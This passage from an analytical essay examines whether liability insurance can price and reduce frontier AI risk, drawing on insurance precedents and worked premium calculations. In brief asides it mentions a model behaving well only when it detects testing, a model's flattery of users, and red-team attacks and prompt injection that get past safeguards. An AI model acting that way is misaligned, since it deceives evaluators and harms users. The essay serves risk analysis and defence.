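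A writer can limit this freedom by saying in advance which features should lead to success, listing failures as well as successes, and checking the rule on an industry that wasn't used to form it. Ideally, a researcher would fill in a new column of the table, such as one for offshore oil drilling, write down a prediction of how insurers had performed before anyone looked it up, and revise the rule if the prediction was wrong.

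Nobody seems to have done this for AI insurance, but Trout's review allows a rough test. One pattern he finds is that insurers make more effort when losses are rare and very large. He reports that studies of pollution insurance, which isn't in the table, fit this pattern. Insurance seems to reduce harm from oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but for frequent, minor pollution it reduces harm slightly at best and sometimes seems to increase it. This is encouraging, but Trout already knew these studies when he described the pattern, so they aren't a true test of it. A leaking tank is also a small event compared with an oil spill or a reactor accident, so insurance may reduce harm from tanks for another reason, such as their being easy to inspect.

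Asbestos is a harder case because the losses were enormous and insurers still did not prevent them. Workers breathed in the fibres in the 1950s and 1960s, but the mass lawsuits came decades later, too late for higher premiums to reduce that exposure. Trout treats long delay as a separate condition that weakens insurers. This is reasonable, but the condition would also have been easy to add after the fact. If every failure leads to another condition, the rules will eventually fit all past cases and be useless for predicting the next one.

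### One precedent or several

The choice of precedent has already led researchers to opposite recommendations. Schwarcz and Wolff rely on cyber insurance and conclude that making AI developers liable may not be the best way to make AI safer. In his 2024 paper, Trout relies on nuclear power and recommends strict liability for catastrophes, with a cap and compulsory insurance. He even claims that none of the usual obstacles to insurers' safety work would be present.

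Much of this disagreement comes from differences between the two industries. Cyber customers can leave a demanding insurer, while nuclear operators have to buy liability cover from a single pool. AI developers don't currently have to buy such cover, so their market is closer to the one Schwarcz and Wolff describe. Trout's account depends on Congress creating something like the nuclear system. But compulsory insurance would not slow AI research or remove attackers. The confidence in the 2024 paper seems too high because nuclear power has so little trouble with fast-moving research or attackers.

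Trout's recommendations changed as he added cases. In 2024 he presented a mutual as one way to keep a monopoly insurer from overcharging. By 2025, after comparing types of insurer across many industries, he preferred a mutual and wanted any compulsory scheme to rule out captives. In his 2026 essay, he uses cyber insurance to argue for continuous monitoring and minimum security standards, and workers' compensation to argue for liability without fault. He also suggests letting developers form a mutual voluntarily and compelling them only if that fails. He may have had other reasons for changing his mind, but the additions deal with problems that nuclear insurers rarely face.

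The difference is clearest when deciding who should pay. Suppose many hospitals use AI agents built on one developer's model, and a fault in the model causes a disaster at many of them. If lawmakers copied nuclear channelling literally, the hospitals would need the insurance and the developer would be protected from liability.

Trout's 2024 paper recommends the reverse, making only the developer liable. He cites research finding that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, and that users can do less to prevent it as models become more autonomous. So even when he relies on one industry, he borrows the idea of a single, clearly liable party but applies it to a different kind of company.

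Aviation has a third arrangement, in which the airline and the manufacturer can both be liable. A similar arrangement for AI would give the hospital a reason to supervise its agent and the developer a reason to fix the model. But insurers would be less sure what each party would owe, and both parties might need cover for the same disaster. Making the developer solely liable is simpler, but it is better only if hospitals can do little to prevent such a disaster.

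## Can the risk of a frontier AI developer be priced?

Whether the law makes the hospital or the developer liable, an insurer has to price the risk. Any insurer can set a price high enough to feel safe, but to reward a safer developer, it also has to know roughly how likely a loss is, what it would cost, and how much a given precaution would reduce either. Insurers can make some of these estimates for the everyday mistakes of businesses that deploy AI. They can also set a price for a catastrophe caused by a developer's model, but they have little basis for tying that price to anything the developer does.

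Insurers have long used a list of nine criteria, the Berliner framework, to judge whether a new risk is insurable. CSIS, citing a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, reports that generative AI fails three of them outright. Insurers can't put a ceiling on possible losses, they don't know how often losses will happen, and they know much less than their customers about the systems they would insure.

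### Counting past claims

The simplest way to estimate a premium is to count past claims. If 1,000 similar customers made 20 claims last year at an average of $50,000, the expected loss is $1,000 per customer. Car insurers can do this because they have millions of similar customers.

Suppose five frontier developers have each operated for five years without a catastrophe, for a total of 25 developer-years. Even if each developer's true chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, there would be about a 7% chance of a record this clean. So the record can't firmly rule out 10%, and it is also consistent with 0.01%. On a $500 million policy, the expected loss would be $50 million a year at 10% and $50,000 a year at 0.01%.

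Deployers have more incidents to count, but incident rates go out of date. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study led by AIUC, compared public reports of AI incidents with measures of AI usage. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. An insurer that applied the 2023 rate to 2025 usage would have expected about five times as many incidents as were reported. According to the study, the data are noisy, and the worst incidents seem to be getting more expensive, so old data would tend to understate their cost.

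More years of data may not fix this. Cyber insurers have 15 to 20 years of incident data, but techUK (2026) reports that it has limited value for prediction because the threats change so fast.

Some existing data still apply to AI. For example, Trout points out in his 2026 essay that insurers already know what an intellectual property lawsuit costs. A false statement by a chatbot can damage a business about as much as the same statement by an employee. Past claims can therefore help insurers estimate the size of ordinary losses, but they are much less useful for estimating how often AI will cause them.

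### Simulating disasters

When disasters are too rare to estimate their risk from past losses alone, insurers simulate them with a catastrophe model. A hurricane model generates thousands of possible storms, works out the wind speed at each insured building, estimates the damage and applies the terms of each policy. If the insurer simulates 10,000 years and ranks them by total loss, the loss in the 40th worst year is roughly the amount it should expect to exceed once in 250 years.

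An AI version of a catastrophe model would replace storms with events such as a faulty update to a popular AI model. The insurer would then estimate which customers use that AI model and how much each would claim. Customers could supply much of that information if asked. But the insurer has no long record of faulty updates, and no equivalent of atmospheric physics, to help it estimate how often a bad one will occur. If it assumes one in 50 years when the truth is one in 500, the catastrophe model will produce a precise-looking premium that is ten times too high.

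Cyber catastrophe models give some idea of how uncertain estimates of a frontier AI developer's risk might be. Trout collected seven estimates made between 2014 and 2023 and thinks they may agree to within a factor of ten after allowing for their different definitions. That is precise enough to help judge whether a risk could bankrupt an insurer, but less useful for setting a premium because it can't distinguish $1 million from $10 million.

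Insurers also tend to put off this work. According to Trout, they prefer to enter a new market by selling limited cover and waiting for claims. They invest in models of how losses happen mainly when a single loss could be very large, as with nuclear accidents and terrorism. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that much of the catastrophe modelling AI insurance needs has not been built yet.

### From a test to a price

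The third method is to test the product itself. Munich Re's guarantee for a fraud detector, described in section 2, is close to the ideal case because a test can measure almost exactly what the policy covers. An insurer can run the detector on old payments whose outcomes the bank already knows and count the frauds it misses.

An agent is harder because it has no single accuracy figure. Schneider and Szpruch, in *The New Frontier*, describe the shift from systems that predict to systems that plan and act. For agents, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a formula that simplifies to:

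premium = loss per error × error rate × usage × adjustments ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Take an airline whose agent handles a million customer conversations a year and can issue refunds. With invented numbers, the calculation might go like this:

1. Evaluators run 10,000 simulated conversations. In 20 of them the agent promises money that the airline doesn't owe. The error rate is 0.2%, or 2,000 errors a year.
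2. The insurer estimates that one error in 20 leads to a claim and that the average claim costs $5,000, based on similar mistakes by human staff. It expects 100 claims, costing $500,000.
3. A red team, whose job is to make the system misbehave, finds that a patient attacker can get the agent to reveal customer records. The insurer thinks such a leak would cost $80 million and has a 1% chance of happening in a year. The policy limit is $50 million, so the expected payout for leaks is another $500,000.
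4. The insurer multiplies the $1 million total by 0.8 for good safeguards, by 1.5 for a risky industry and by 1.25 because the same fault could hit its other customers. This gives $1.5 million.
5. It wants a 25% profit margin, so it divides by 0.75 and charges $2 million, or 4% of the limit.

The first two steps are reasonably reliable. With 20 failures in 10,000 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 31 per 10,000, so the expected loss from refund promises is between roughly $300,000 and $775,000. More tests would narrow that range.

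The evidence for the 1% in step 3 is much weaker. A red team can show that an attack works and how much damage it could do, but not how often somebody will try it. If the true chance is 5%, the expected payout for leaks is $2.5 million, and running more simulated conversations would not reveal the mistake. The three adjustments in step 4 are judgments too.

Joerg Proeve, a consultant to insurers, writes in *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* (Insurance Thought Leadership) that he has seen no public demonstration of every step needed to turn a test result into an estimate of the frequency and size of losses, and then into a price. Most technology companies can still buy a standard policy priced on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, without any test of the AI.

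Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, try to build the chain from logs of what an agent did. They score each action by how hard it would be to reverse, how much it could affect and a few other features. They then combine the score with the value of what the customer has at stake, and apply the deductible and the limit:

expected claim = chance of a claim × agent's share of the blame × average insured loss

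On simulated customers, this cut the average pricing error to $569 per task, from about $17,700 when everybody was charged the same. But the simulated losses came from rules the researchers had to invent for what each action would cost, because no history of agent claims exists yet. On 5,000 logs of coding agents, the score ranked a bad run as riskier than a good one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

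Xu and colleagues also conclude that a general-purpose agent is not insurable by itself. An insurer needs an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, because otherwise it has no comparable cases to learn from. That is a serious problem for insuring frontier developers, whose main product is a general-purpose model.

Tests are also poor at measuring very rare failures. Suppose evaluators make 10,000 attempts to get dangerous help from a model and every attempt fails. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. To show that it is below one in ten million, they would need about 30 million attempts without a success. Those attempts would also have to be representative of what real users will try, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

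### A thousand policies and one model

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10 million each, and every policy has a 1% chance a year of a total loss. It expects ten losses, costing $100 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year strays from the average, is:

$10 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) = about $31 million

The insurer would pay more than $200 million in fewer than one year in 500. If it collects $150 million in premiums, it needs only a modest reserve.

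Now suppose that all 1,000 customers depend on the same AI model, and that only a fault in the model can cause a loss. Each customer still has a 1% chance of a loss, and the insurer still expects to pay $100 million in an average year. But in 99 years out of 100 it pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $10 billion, equal to 67 years of premiums. The standard deviation of its annual payout is now about $1 billion.

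This also makes each policy far more expensive. To be able to pay every claim, the insurer needs access to $10 billion. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, they have to earn $800 million, or $800,000 per policy. Adding the expected loss of $100,000 brings the price to $900,000, which is 9% of the limit. With independent losses, the insurer might set aside $200 million, and the same return would add only $16,000 per policy. The gap is smaller in practice because an AI disaster and a hurricane are unlikely to happen together, so insurers can use the same capital to back both kinds of policy.

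Selling more policies doesn't remove a shared risk. Xu and colleagues give a formula for what remains. If *q* is the chance of a shared fault, then as the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss (the square of its standard deviation) approaches:

*q* × (1 − *q*) × (average loss with the fault − average loss without it)²

If only half of each customer's 1% risk comes from the shared model and the rest from the customer's own mistakes, the standard deviation for the 1,000 policies is still about $700 million.

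Real deployers are less tightly linked than in the extreme case. Three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, but each offers several models, and most companies building on them keep a backup from a competitor. These alternatives help a lot in an outage, but less when a model keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers, because somebody has to notice the problem before switching. In 2025 OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model in a way that made it flatter users and reinforce some people's delusions, and withdrew the change about a week later.

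Insurers currently deal with this risk by setting low limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. An exclusion protects the insurer, but the deployers still suffer the loss. If they sue the developer, a thousand separate losses can become claims on the developer's single policy. An insurer of frontier developers would have only a handful of such policies to spread the risk across, and several might face claims at once because some techniques for getting around safeguards work on models from several developers.

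### Will the test still apply?

AI models can change a lot within a policy year. The same study reports that the length of the tasks agents can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the agent at renewal may be able to complete tasks eight times as long as the agent the insurer tested a year earlier could.

The obvious remedy is to keep testing. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023), an early attempt to quantify the risk of a medical AI, suggested adjusting the premium as the system changes. Some standards now require technical tests every quarter, which seems workable for an AI agent that handles an airline's refunds.

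Quarterly testing is less adequate for a developer, because a test may come weeks after a dangerous model has gone on sale. The insurer would have to test each model before release. It could then delay launches, and a developer that can manage without insurance has little reason to agree to that.

A new model can also change the risk for people who don't use it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. If attackers get access to such a model, a company's insurance becomes too cheap for the risk it covers, even though the company hasn't changed.

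The tests themselves may also be unsuitable for pricing risk. In a June 2026 report that Proeve quotes, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that existing evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". They measure performance under controlled conditions, while losses happen in use. Proeve adds that a model's measured rate of invented answers depends on the questions, the evaluator, the version of the model and the business it is used in. A model may also refuse a dangerous request at first but give way by the tenth message, so a test with one message per conversation would make it look safer than it is.

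A model might even behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately installed software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test, and the cars polluted far more on the road than in the test. Training that rewards good behaviour in tests could conceivably produce the same result in an AI model without anyone intending it.

The best reply is for insurers to observe real use as well. A developer or cloud provider can record which tools an agent uses, how often safeguards block a request and how often a human steps in. Insurers could use these records much as car insurers use data from monitoring devices, and they would soon notice common failures. But there may be no warning signs to observe before a rare catastrophe.

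Even an imperfect test can show which of two companies is more careful. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models. The models were about equally capable, but the results varied greatly, apparently because their safeguards differed. An insurer could reasonably charge the worst performer more than the best, but it would still be guessing at the overall level of risk, and therefore at how much more to charge.

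### Attackers, developers and courts

Step 3 of the airline example showed how hard it is to price an attack. The AIUC-led study concedes that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse. Its most promising answer is to reward defences that work by design. One technique, called CaMeL, separates the instructions an agent follows from the data it reads, which makes it much harder for a malicious web page to take control of the agent. An insurer can check for this defence without predicting how many malicious pages there will be. Trout similarly suggests that insurers could require such protection before they offer cover. It doesn't help when the user is the criminal, such as someone who asks a model for help with a weapon, because the harmful request is then part of the instructions rather than the data.

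Developers also know much more about their models than any insurer does, which can lead to adverse selection. Suppose an insurer thinks a typical developer has a 2% chance of a $500 million loss. It adds 50% to the expected loss of $10 million and charges $15 million. A careful developer that privately puts its risk at 0.5% expects to lose only $2.5 million, so it may well decline the cover, leaving the insurer with riskier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside assessments of AI companies, says insurance could turn private knowledge about safety into a visible price, but warns that adverse selection can prevent meaningful cover.

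Insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that give auditors deeper access, but Insurance Thought Leadership's article describes two obstacles. Customers fear that an insurer will use what it learns against them in a claim dispute. And an insurer may prefer not to look for weaknesses, because it may be sued if it finds one and doesn't act on it. Proeve also objects that test results aren't independent when the company that runs the tests sells the insurance, as Armilla and AIUC do. He wants a separate body to stand between the two sides, as a credit rating agency does between borrower and lender, though the poor performance of those agencies before 2008 is a reason for some doubt about that model.

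An insurer that understood the technology perfectly would still have to guess about the law. If the chance that a court would hold a developer liable could be from 20% to 80%, the expected payout is uncertain by a factor of four. Trout notes that the supply of liability insurance depends on law that is stable, or at least changes slowly and predictably. Legal risk is also correlated, because a single appeal ruling can raise the expected cost of every policy at once. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, unexpected changes in legal doctrine contributed to the near-collapse of American liability insurance in the 1980s.

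Courts will answer some of these questions in time. CSIS, using data compiled by Testudo, reports that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. Each judgment should help insurers assess similar claims. But a copyright ruling won't help them much in estimating who would owe what if a third party used a model to attack a power grid.

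Trout's general reply to the pricing objections is that a government agency would struggle with the same uncertainty. He is probably right, but that doesn't mean insurers would do better, and an agency can order a precaution without having to make a profit on its estimate of the risk.

### What insurers would charge, and how much they would cover

Trout asked people in the industry what catastrophe cover might cost if the law required frontier developers to buy it. He concludes that a few large specialist insurers might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at about 6% to 10% of the limit per year. At 8%, $300 million of cover would cost $24 million a year. He puts typical premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit for cyber cover and 0.3% to 3% for technology companies' errors-and-omissions cover. The average nuclear liability premium in section 5 is about 0.2%. The AI figures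 are only a rough guide because they come from private conversations about a product that hardly exists.

That price alone is not enough to infer the probability of a full payout, because it also includes a charge for capital and a margin for uncertainty. If insurers simply added 50% to the expected loss, a premium of 6% to 10% would imply a 4% to 7% chance of a full payout each year. But in the example of 1,000 policies, the premium reached 9% with a chance of only 1%, because of the capital that a correlated loss ties up. A developer that paid 8% therefore could not tell how much of that was due to its own conduct.

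Trout expects the supply of cover to fail much beyond $500 million, which is roughly what insurers might knowingly sell to one developer. The industry as a whole can pay far more across thousands of policies, including many that don't mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. It expects limited cover for catastrophes below about $50 billion and virtually none above that.

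Insurers could pass some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up the money in advance and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. This is expensive because a billion dollars of cover requires setting aside a billion dollars, and such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Before the bonds' market price could show how dangerous investors think frontier AI is, as some people hope it would, investors would need somebody to assess the risk for them, which is the problem insurers already have.

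None of this comes close to covering the worst disasters. The same study puts the direct health-related losses of Covid-19 in the United States at over $10 trillion. A pandemic on that scale, started with the help of an AI model, would cost hundreds of times what private insurers could pay.

### Losses with nobody left to compensate

Insurance moves money from people who escaped a loss to people who suffered one. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody could make a claim, pay it or enforce a judgment. Some experts fear that AI systems beyond human control could cause human extinction, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* accepts that no institution can insure against that risk.

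This can make a more dangerous model less expensive to insure. Suppose one model has a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 billion accident. An insurer that covers the full amount expects to pay $10 million a year. A second model has a 0.9% chance a year of causing the same accident and a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. The expected payout for the second model is $9 million, so a purely commercial insurer would charge less to cover it.

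A milder version of the problem applies to disasters that people survive. Once the damage exceeds an insurer's capital, the insurer is judgment-proof too, so, as with a policy limit, it saves nothing by preventing damage beyond that point.

Some harms have living victims but still produce no claims. Trout admits that insurance struggles when courts can't identify who caused the harm. His example is the slow decline of American newsrooms, which has many causes and no obvious defendant.

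The AIUC-led study suggests that insuring smaller disasters related to extinction might help control the larger risk. This would work for precautions that reduce both risks. Protecting a model from theft, for example, could prevent an insurable cyberattack as well as something much worse. It would fail for precautions that only prevent the worst case, because they would never save an insurer money. As a partial remedy, Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of the study's many co-authors, has proposed that courts award extra punitive damages after an accident that could easily have become a catastrophe too large to compensate. Part of the uninsurable risk would then show up in claims that somebody can pay. This would only work if a smaller accident happened first and a court recognised how close it came to catastrophe.

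## When does an insurer's self-interest make its customers safer?

An insurer that priced a developer's risk perfectly might still not make the developer safer. If the developer already takes every precaution worth its cost, a correct premium gives it no reason to change. If it takes too few, the insurer must be able to correct that and must gain from doing so. Trout, who works for AIUC, builds his 2025 framework on these two steps. He first asks what makes a company careless before it buys insurance, which determines the potential for a net regulatory effect. He then asks how much of that potential an insurer will realise, given that its cover also creates moral hazard.

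As with the building owner in section 1, insurers can improve on liability alone only when a company's incentives or judgment are flawed. Trout finds several such flaws in frontier AI, mostly involving rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders.

### A $300 million safety measure

The best-studied problem is that a company may be judgment-proof. Suppose a frontier developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, for which it would be fully liable. A safety measure that costs $300 million a year would reduce the chance to 0.5%. The measure saves society more than it costs:

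0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million a year

The developer has $10 billion in assets and no insurance, so it can lose at most $10 billion. The measure saves it 0.5% of that, or $50 million a year, so the developer has no financial reason to spend $300 million on it.

Now suppose the developer has $20 billion of liability cover from an insurer that charges exactly its expected payout and lowers the premium as soon as the developer adopts the measure. The premium falls from $200 million to $100 million. The developer also saves the same $50 million as before, because the harm is far larger than the policy and a disaster would still wipe out the developer's own $10 billion. Its total saving is $150 million, half of what the measure costs.

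As long as the harm exceeds the developer's assets and cover combined, the developer saves 0.5% of that combined amount. The two must therefore reach $60 billion before the measure pays for itself:

| Developer's assets | Cover | Yearly saving from the measure | Worth $300 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | None | $50 million | No |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $52.5 million | No |
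| $10 billion | $20 billion | $150 million | No |
| $10 billion | $50 billion | $300 million | Breaks even |
| $10 billion | $90 billion | $500 million | Yes |

The second row is the realistic one, because insurers might knowingly sell one developer roughly $500 million of coverage at most (section 8). That coverage adds $2.5 million to the developer's financial incentive to be careful.

Cover of $20 billion could still have a net regulatory effect. If a different measure worked equally well but cost $100 million, an insured developer would adopt it and an uninsured one would reject it. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that find strong evidence that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm they cause, and he reads Boomhower's study of drilling as showing that compulsory insurance can help.

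If the insurer ignored the measure and charged a flat $200 million, the developer would save $50 million by adopting it, the same as if it had no insurance. The cover would create no moral hazard for this disaster, which ruins the developer either way. It would create moral hazard for a $15 billion accident, which would cost an uninsured developer its $10 billion but cost a developer with $20 billion of flat-priced cover nothing. Badly priced insurance therefore weakens safety incentives most when the policy is large enough to cover the whole loss.

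### Would a condition of cover work better?

The insurer could refuse to cover any developer that hasn't adopted the $300 million measure. The developer would weigh the $300 million against everything it gains from having a policy. If its customers, its lenders or the law requires it to have insurance, it will pay for the measure to protect its whole business. Otherwise, it will probably operate without insurance.

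The insurer might not want to set this condition, however. The measure saves the insurer $100 million a year in expected claims and the developer $50 million, but the developer spends $300 million on it. Both could do better with a policy that leaves out the condition and costs somewhat more, and a competing insurer could offer one. Even an insurer with no competitors might prefer such a policy, because a developer that doesn't have to spend $300 million on safety can afford a higher premium.

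An insurer might require a safety measure that its expected savings don't justify if a $20 billion payout threatened its survival, because its managers and regulators would then worry about more than the average cost of claims. Making the measure a condition of cover can therefore work where a discount fails, but only if the developer needs the cover and the insurer is worried enough about such a payout to insist.

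### What a trillion-dollar valuation changes

The assumption that the developer has only $10 billion to lose may be wrong. Trout asked whether real companies could pay $20 billion in damages, which he took to be the most that insurers cover for any company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, as each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not.

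OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. When Trout wrote, investors had valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion, but both were losing money. Most of their assets were software, know-how and staff who were free to leave. To pay $20 billion, they would have needed investors to put in more money just after a disaster.

OpenAI's position now looks much stronger. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, OpenAI could raise $20 billion by selling about 1.4% of the company. Even if a disaster destroyed nine-tenths of its value, $20 billion would be about a seventh of the remaining $140 billion. OpenAI is therefore probably not judgment-proof for a loss of that size.

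The claim still holds for the worst cases. A company's valuation is an estimate of its future profits, and a catastrophe could end those profits just when victims need the money, because customers might leave and governments might shut the model down. An essay in Noema argues that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. At $2.5 million per person, the figure section 4 used for airline passengers, the damages would be $2.5 trillion.

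The developer's valuation may matter more for how careful it is than for how much victims receive. Shareholders lose the value of their shares in a disaster even if no court can collect that value for victims. Suppose the disaster in the worked example would cost shareholders the company's $10 billion of assets and another $50 billion in future profits. The measure would then save them 0.5% of $60 billion, or $300 million, and would break even without insurance.

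Trout discusses a version of this idea by the economists Evans and Gilpatric, who point out that owners also lose future profits when a company fails. But they show that wanting to survive can also make a company less careful. A start-up has a reason to spend on growth rather than safety if it is more likely to fail by falling behind its competitors than by causing a disaster. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in that position. A trillion-dollar valuation doesn't remove the pressure, because investors pay that much only if they expect very fast growth.

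He concludes that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem, which surprised him because he had argued the opposite in 2024. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. That is only an intuition about two people, but if he is right, insurers would have to correct other problems to make much difference, and most of those are harder to correct with a premium.

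### Problems that a fair price leaves alone

Competition between developers encourages some safety work. Customers notice when a model invents facts, so a company that fixes this gains business. But few customers can tell whether a developer has reduced the chance of a rare catastrophe, so spending on that brings little competitive advantage and may delay a release.

Trout offers three kinds of evidence that developers neglect such risks. Journalists have reported rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI closed its team for controlling AI systems more capable than humans. In a survey, 70% of machine-learning experts thought safety research should have more priority. Fewer people answered "much more" when the survey's examples included biased decisions as well as larger dangers, and Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. This evidence makes neglect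 plausible, but opinions about research priorities can't show which precautions would have been worth their cost.

Trout admits that fair premiums alone would do nothing about the race between developers. A developer that can pay its damages faces the same expected cost with or without insurance, so it has the same reasons to hurry. To change that, an insurer would have to impose safety rules or do safety research itself. It might be willing to, because it has no stake in which of its customers wins. This seriously limits how well price can regulate developers, since racing is probably a bigger problem than insolvency for the largest of them.

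Safety research is also easy to copy. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would reduce expected damages by $40 million at each of five developers. Together they would save $200 million, but a developer that paid for the research alone would save only $40 million. An insurer that covers all five would gain enough to fund it. Trout doesn't expect insurers to pay for entirely new ways of building AI, because those wouldn't reduce claims on the products they already cover.

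Developers also share a reputation, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. One company's disaster could lead to rules or boycotts that hurt all of them, and each would like the others to pay for preventing it. Even if every developer means well, the risk that one of them releases a dangerous model by mistake grows with the number of developers. If five companies each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases such a model is 23%. With ten companies it is 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. An insurer that reviews every release could catch a single company's mistake, but a flaw in the insurer's test might lead it to approve dangerous models from every company.

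Companies can also become less careful when they expect government help. If officials consider AI essential to the economy or national security, developers may expect emergency loans or contracts after a disaster. It is unclear how much this matters. Trout's brief look at the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill found little government help for the companies responsible, and he notes that a government angry enough to crack down on AI is less likely to rescue its developers.

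Overconfidence may be a better reason to involve insurers. People tend to treat very small risks as zero, and start-up founders are more optimistic than most. The developer most willing to rush ahead may also underestimate the danger most. Insurers have more practice with rare losses, and European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. But overconfident people also buy too little insurance, so the developers that most need an outside assessment of their risks are the least likely to buy a policy.

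### Will the insurer make the effort?

In his second step, Trout considers the customer, the risk, the insurer and the market. Insurers put more work into large companies than into households, because one inspection can protect a large policy and companies keep better records. Frontier developers suit this approach well because they are few and large, and can record what their models do. CSIS objects that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether their customers' claimed safeguards exist. This is a fair objection for most deployers, but a developer could show an insurer far more if it had a reason to.

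A very large policy also gives the insurer a strong reason to inspect the customer first, because waiting for claims would be too risky (section 8). But the people who choose the customers may not share the insurer's interest in careful inspection. Trout mentions research on underwriters who sell as many policies as they can now and leave the losses to their successors. This is easy to do when a risk might produce no claims for ten years. A mutual has a clearer reason to prevent losses, though its members may be slow to impose expensive rules on themselves.

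### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Some of the best evidence that insurers can improve safety by charging for risk comes from petrol stations. Most underground fuel tanks in the United States were once bare steel, which rusts and lets fuel leak into drinking water. A large leak can cost more to clean up than a small station is worth, so many owners were judgment-proof. From the late 1980s, federal rules required owners to show they could pay for leaks, through either at least $1 million of private insurance or an equivalent state fund.

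Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that charged every tank owner the same small fee, typically about $100 a year per tank, and got most of their money from fuel taxes. These funds resembled the insurer in section 1 that only pays claims. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its tax and kept its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

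*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared what happened next. Private insurers charged much more for tanks that were likely to leak. In 2004 one large insurer, Zurich, charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more to buy than a single-walled one, but it saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, after discounting later savings. The better tank therefore paid for itself, unlike the safety measure in the worked example.

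The researchers used records on about 236,000 tanks from 1990 to 2003. They counted the leaks reported each year for every 100 sites, including sites that had closed:

| State | 1990 to 1994 | 1996 to 2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

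Leaks fell everywhere as federal rules forced owners to replace or improve old tanks, but the annual number of leaks per 100 sites fell by 1.53 more in Michigan than in Illinois. Across Michigan's roughly 26,000 sites, that is about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average of $125,000 per clean-up, Michigan saved about $400 million.

The share of sites still operating fell by almost the same amount in Michigan and Illinois, so Michigan did not simply close more stations. Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that owners with private insurance hid more leaks to avoid a higher premium, because failing to report a suspected leak carried a fine of $11,000 a day and buyers normally tested a site before purchase.

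The figure of 3,200 may still be too high, because Michigan started with more leaks and so had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as in Illinois, it would have reached about 3.5 per 100 sites. Compared with that, the actual rate of 2.56 implies about 2,000 leaks avoided, which would still be a large effect. A more basic weakness is that only one state changed its system, so something else happening in Michigan at the time could explain part of the difference.

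The study also compares private insurance with state insurance, and every station in it was insured. It shows that charging for risk can undo much of the carelessness that flat-priced cover allows, but not that insurance made stations safer than liability alone would have. That seems likely for small stations, whose owners could otherwise have escaped the largest bills through bankruptcy. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that insurance can lead such owners to take the right amount of care even where fines and safety mandates fail.

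The insurers in Michigan had an easier job than insurers of AI do. They knew why tanks leaked and could judge which ones were more likely to leak by their age and material. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution seems to have worked less well (section 7).

### What workers' compensation can show

Trout's other hopeful example is the halving of American workplace injury rates after states passed workers' compensation laws (section 7). It is much weaker evidence than the fuel tank example because he cites a trend with no comparison group. A 50% fall over 19 years is about 3.6% a year, which new machinery or a shift towards safer jobs could have produced.

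The laws also made employers liable for more injuries at the same time as they gave insurers a larger role in covering them, so even a sudden fall in injuries could have come from either change. A better study would compare states that acted in different years, and would separate employers that bought insurance from those that paid for injuries themselves.

### Fewer lawsuits or less harm?

A liability insurer can save money by making negligence harder to prove (section 1), and this may pay better than preventing harm. Return to the developer with $20 billion of cover, and suppose that victims have to prove negligence and would succeed 40% of the time. With a 1% yearly chance of disaster, the insurer expects to pay:

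1% × 40% × $20 billion = $80 million a year

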